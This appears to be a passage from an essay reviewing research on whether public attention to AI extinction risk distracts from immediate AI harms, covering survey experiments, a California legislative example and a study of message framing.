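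Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies to the broader complaint, which Ng and Bender also make, that talk of extinction is a distraction. The complaint would hold if people had a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society. But concern about extinction could make them take the whole subject more seriously, and some of the extra attention could go to present harms. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after extinction became a major news story in 2023. ChatGPT's popularity could explain much of that increase, and Häggström doesn't treat the evidence as conclusive.

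Häggström thinks a more basic question is whether the extinction risk is real. If it is imaginary, money spent on it is wasted, and if it is real, trying to silence the people who warn about it is a mistake. That is right, but a real risk can still get too much attention compared with other real risks. Häggström would like the people focused on extinction and those focused on other AI harms to unite against people who want AI companies to race ahead without restrictions. Both camps need companies to be able to control their systems, whether to prevent racist answers or a takeover.

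The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

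Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms did not fall. They rose by 0.18 in the first experiment, with weaker evidence of a rise in the third. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

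One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found no significant effect, so the drop may well have been due to chance.

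The experiments used only five headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of news coverage, and they measured opinions rather than budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look at what politicians have done. California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though it is only one state. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, while accepting that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little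 to prevent a takeover. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.)

Even people who fear extinction may have reason to talk about it less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising the public in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential. A campaign about jobs could win support for measures that would also reduce the risk of a takeover, such as audits or the option to slow down. But it could just as easily end in a retraining programme, which wouldn't reduce that risk.
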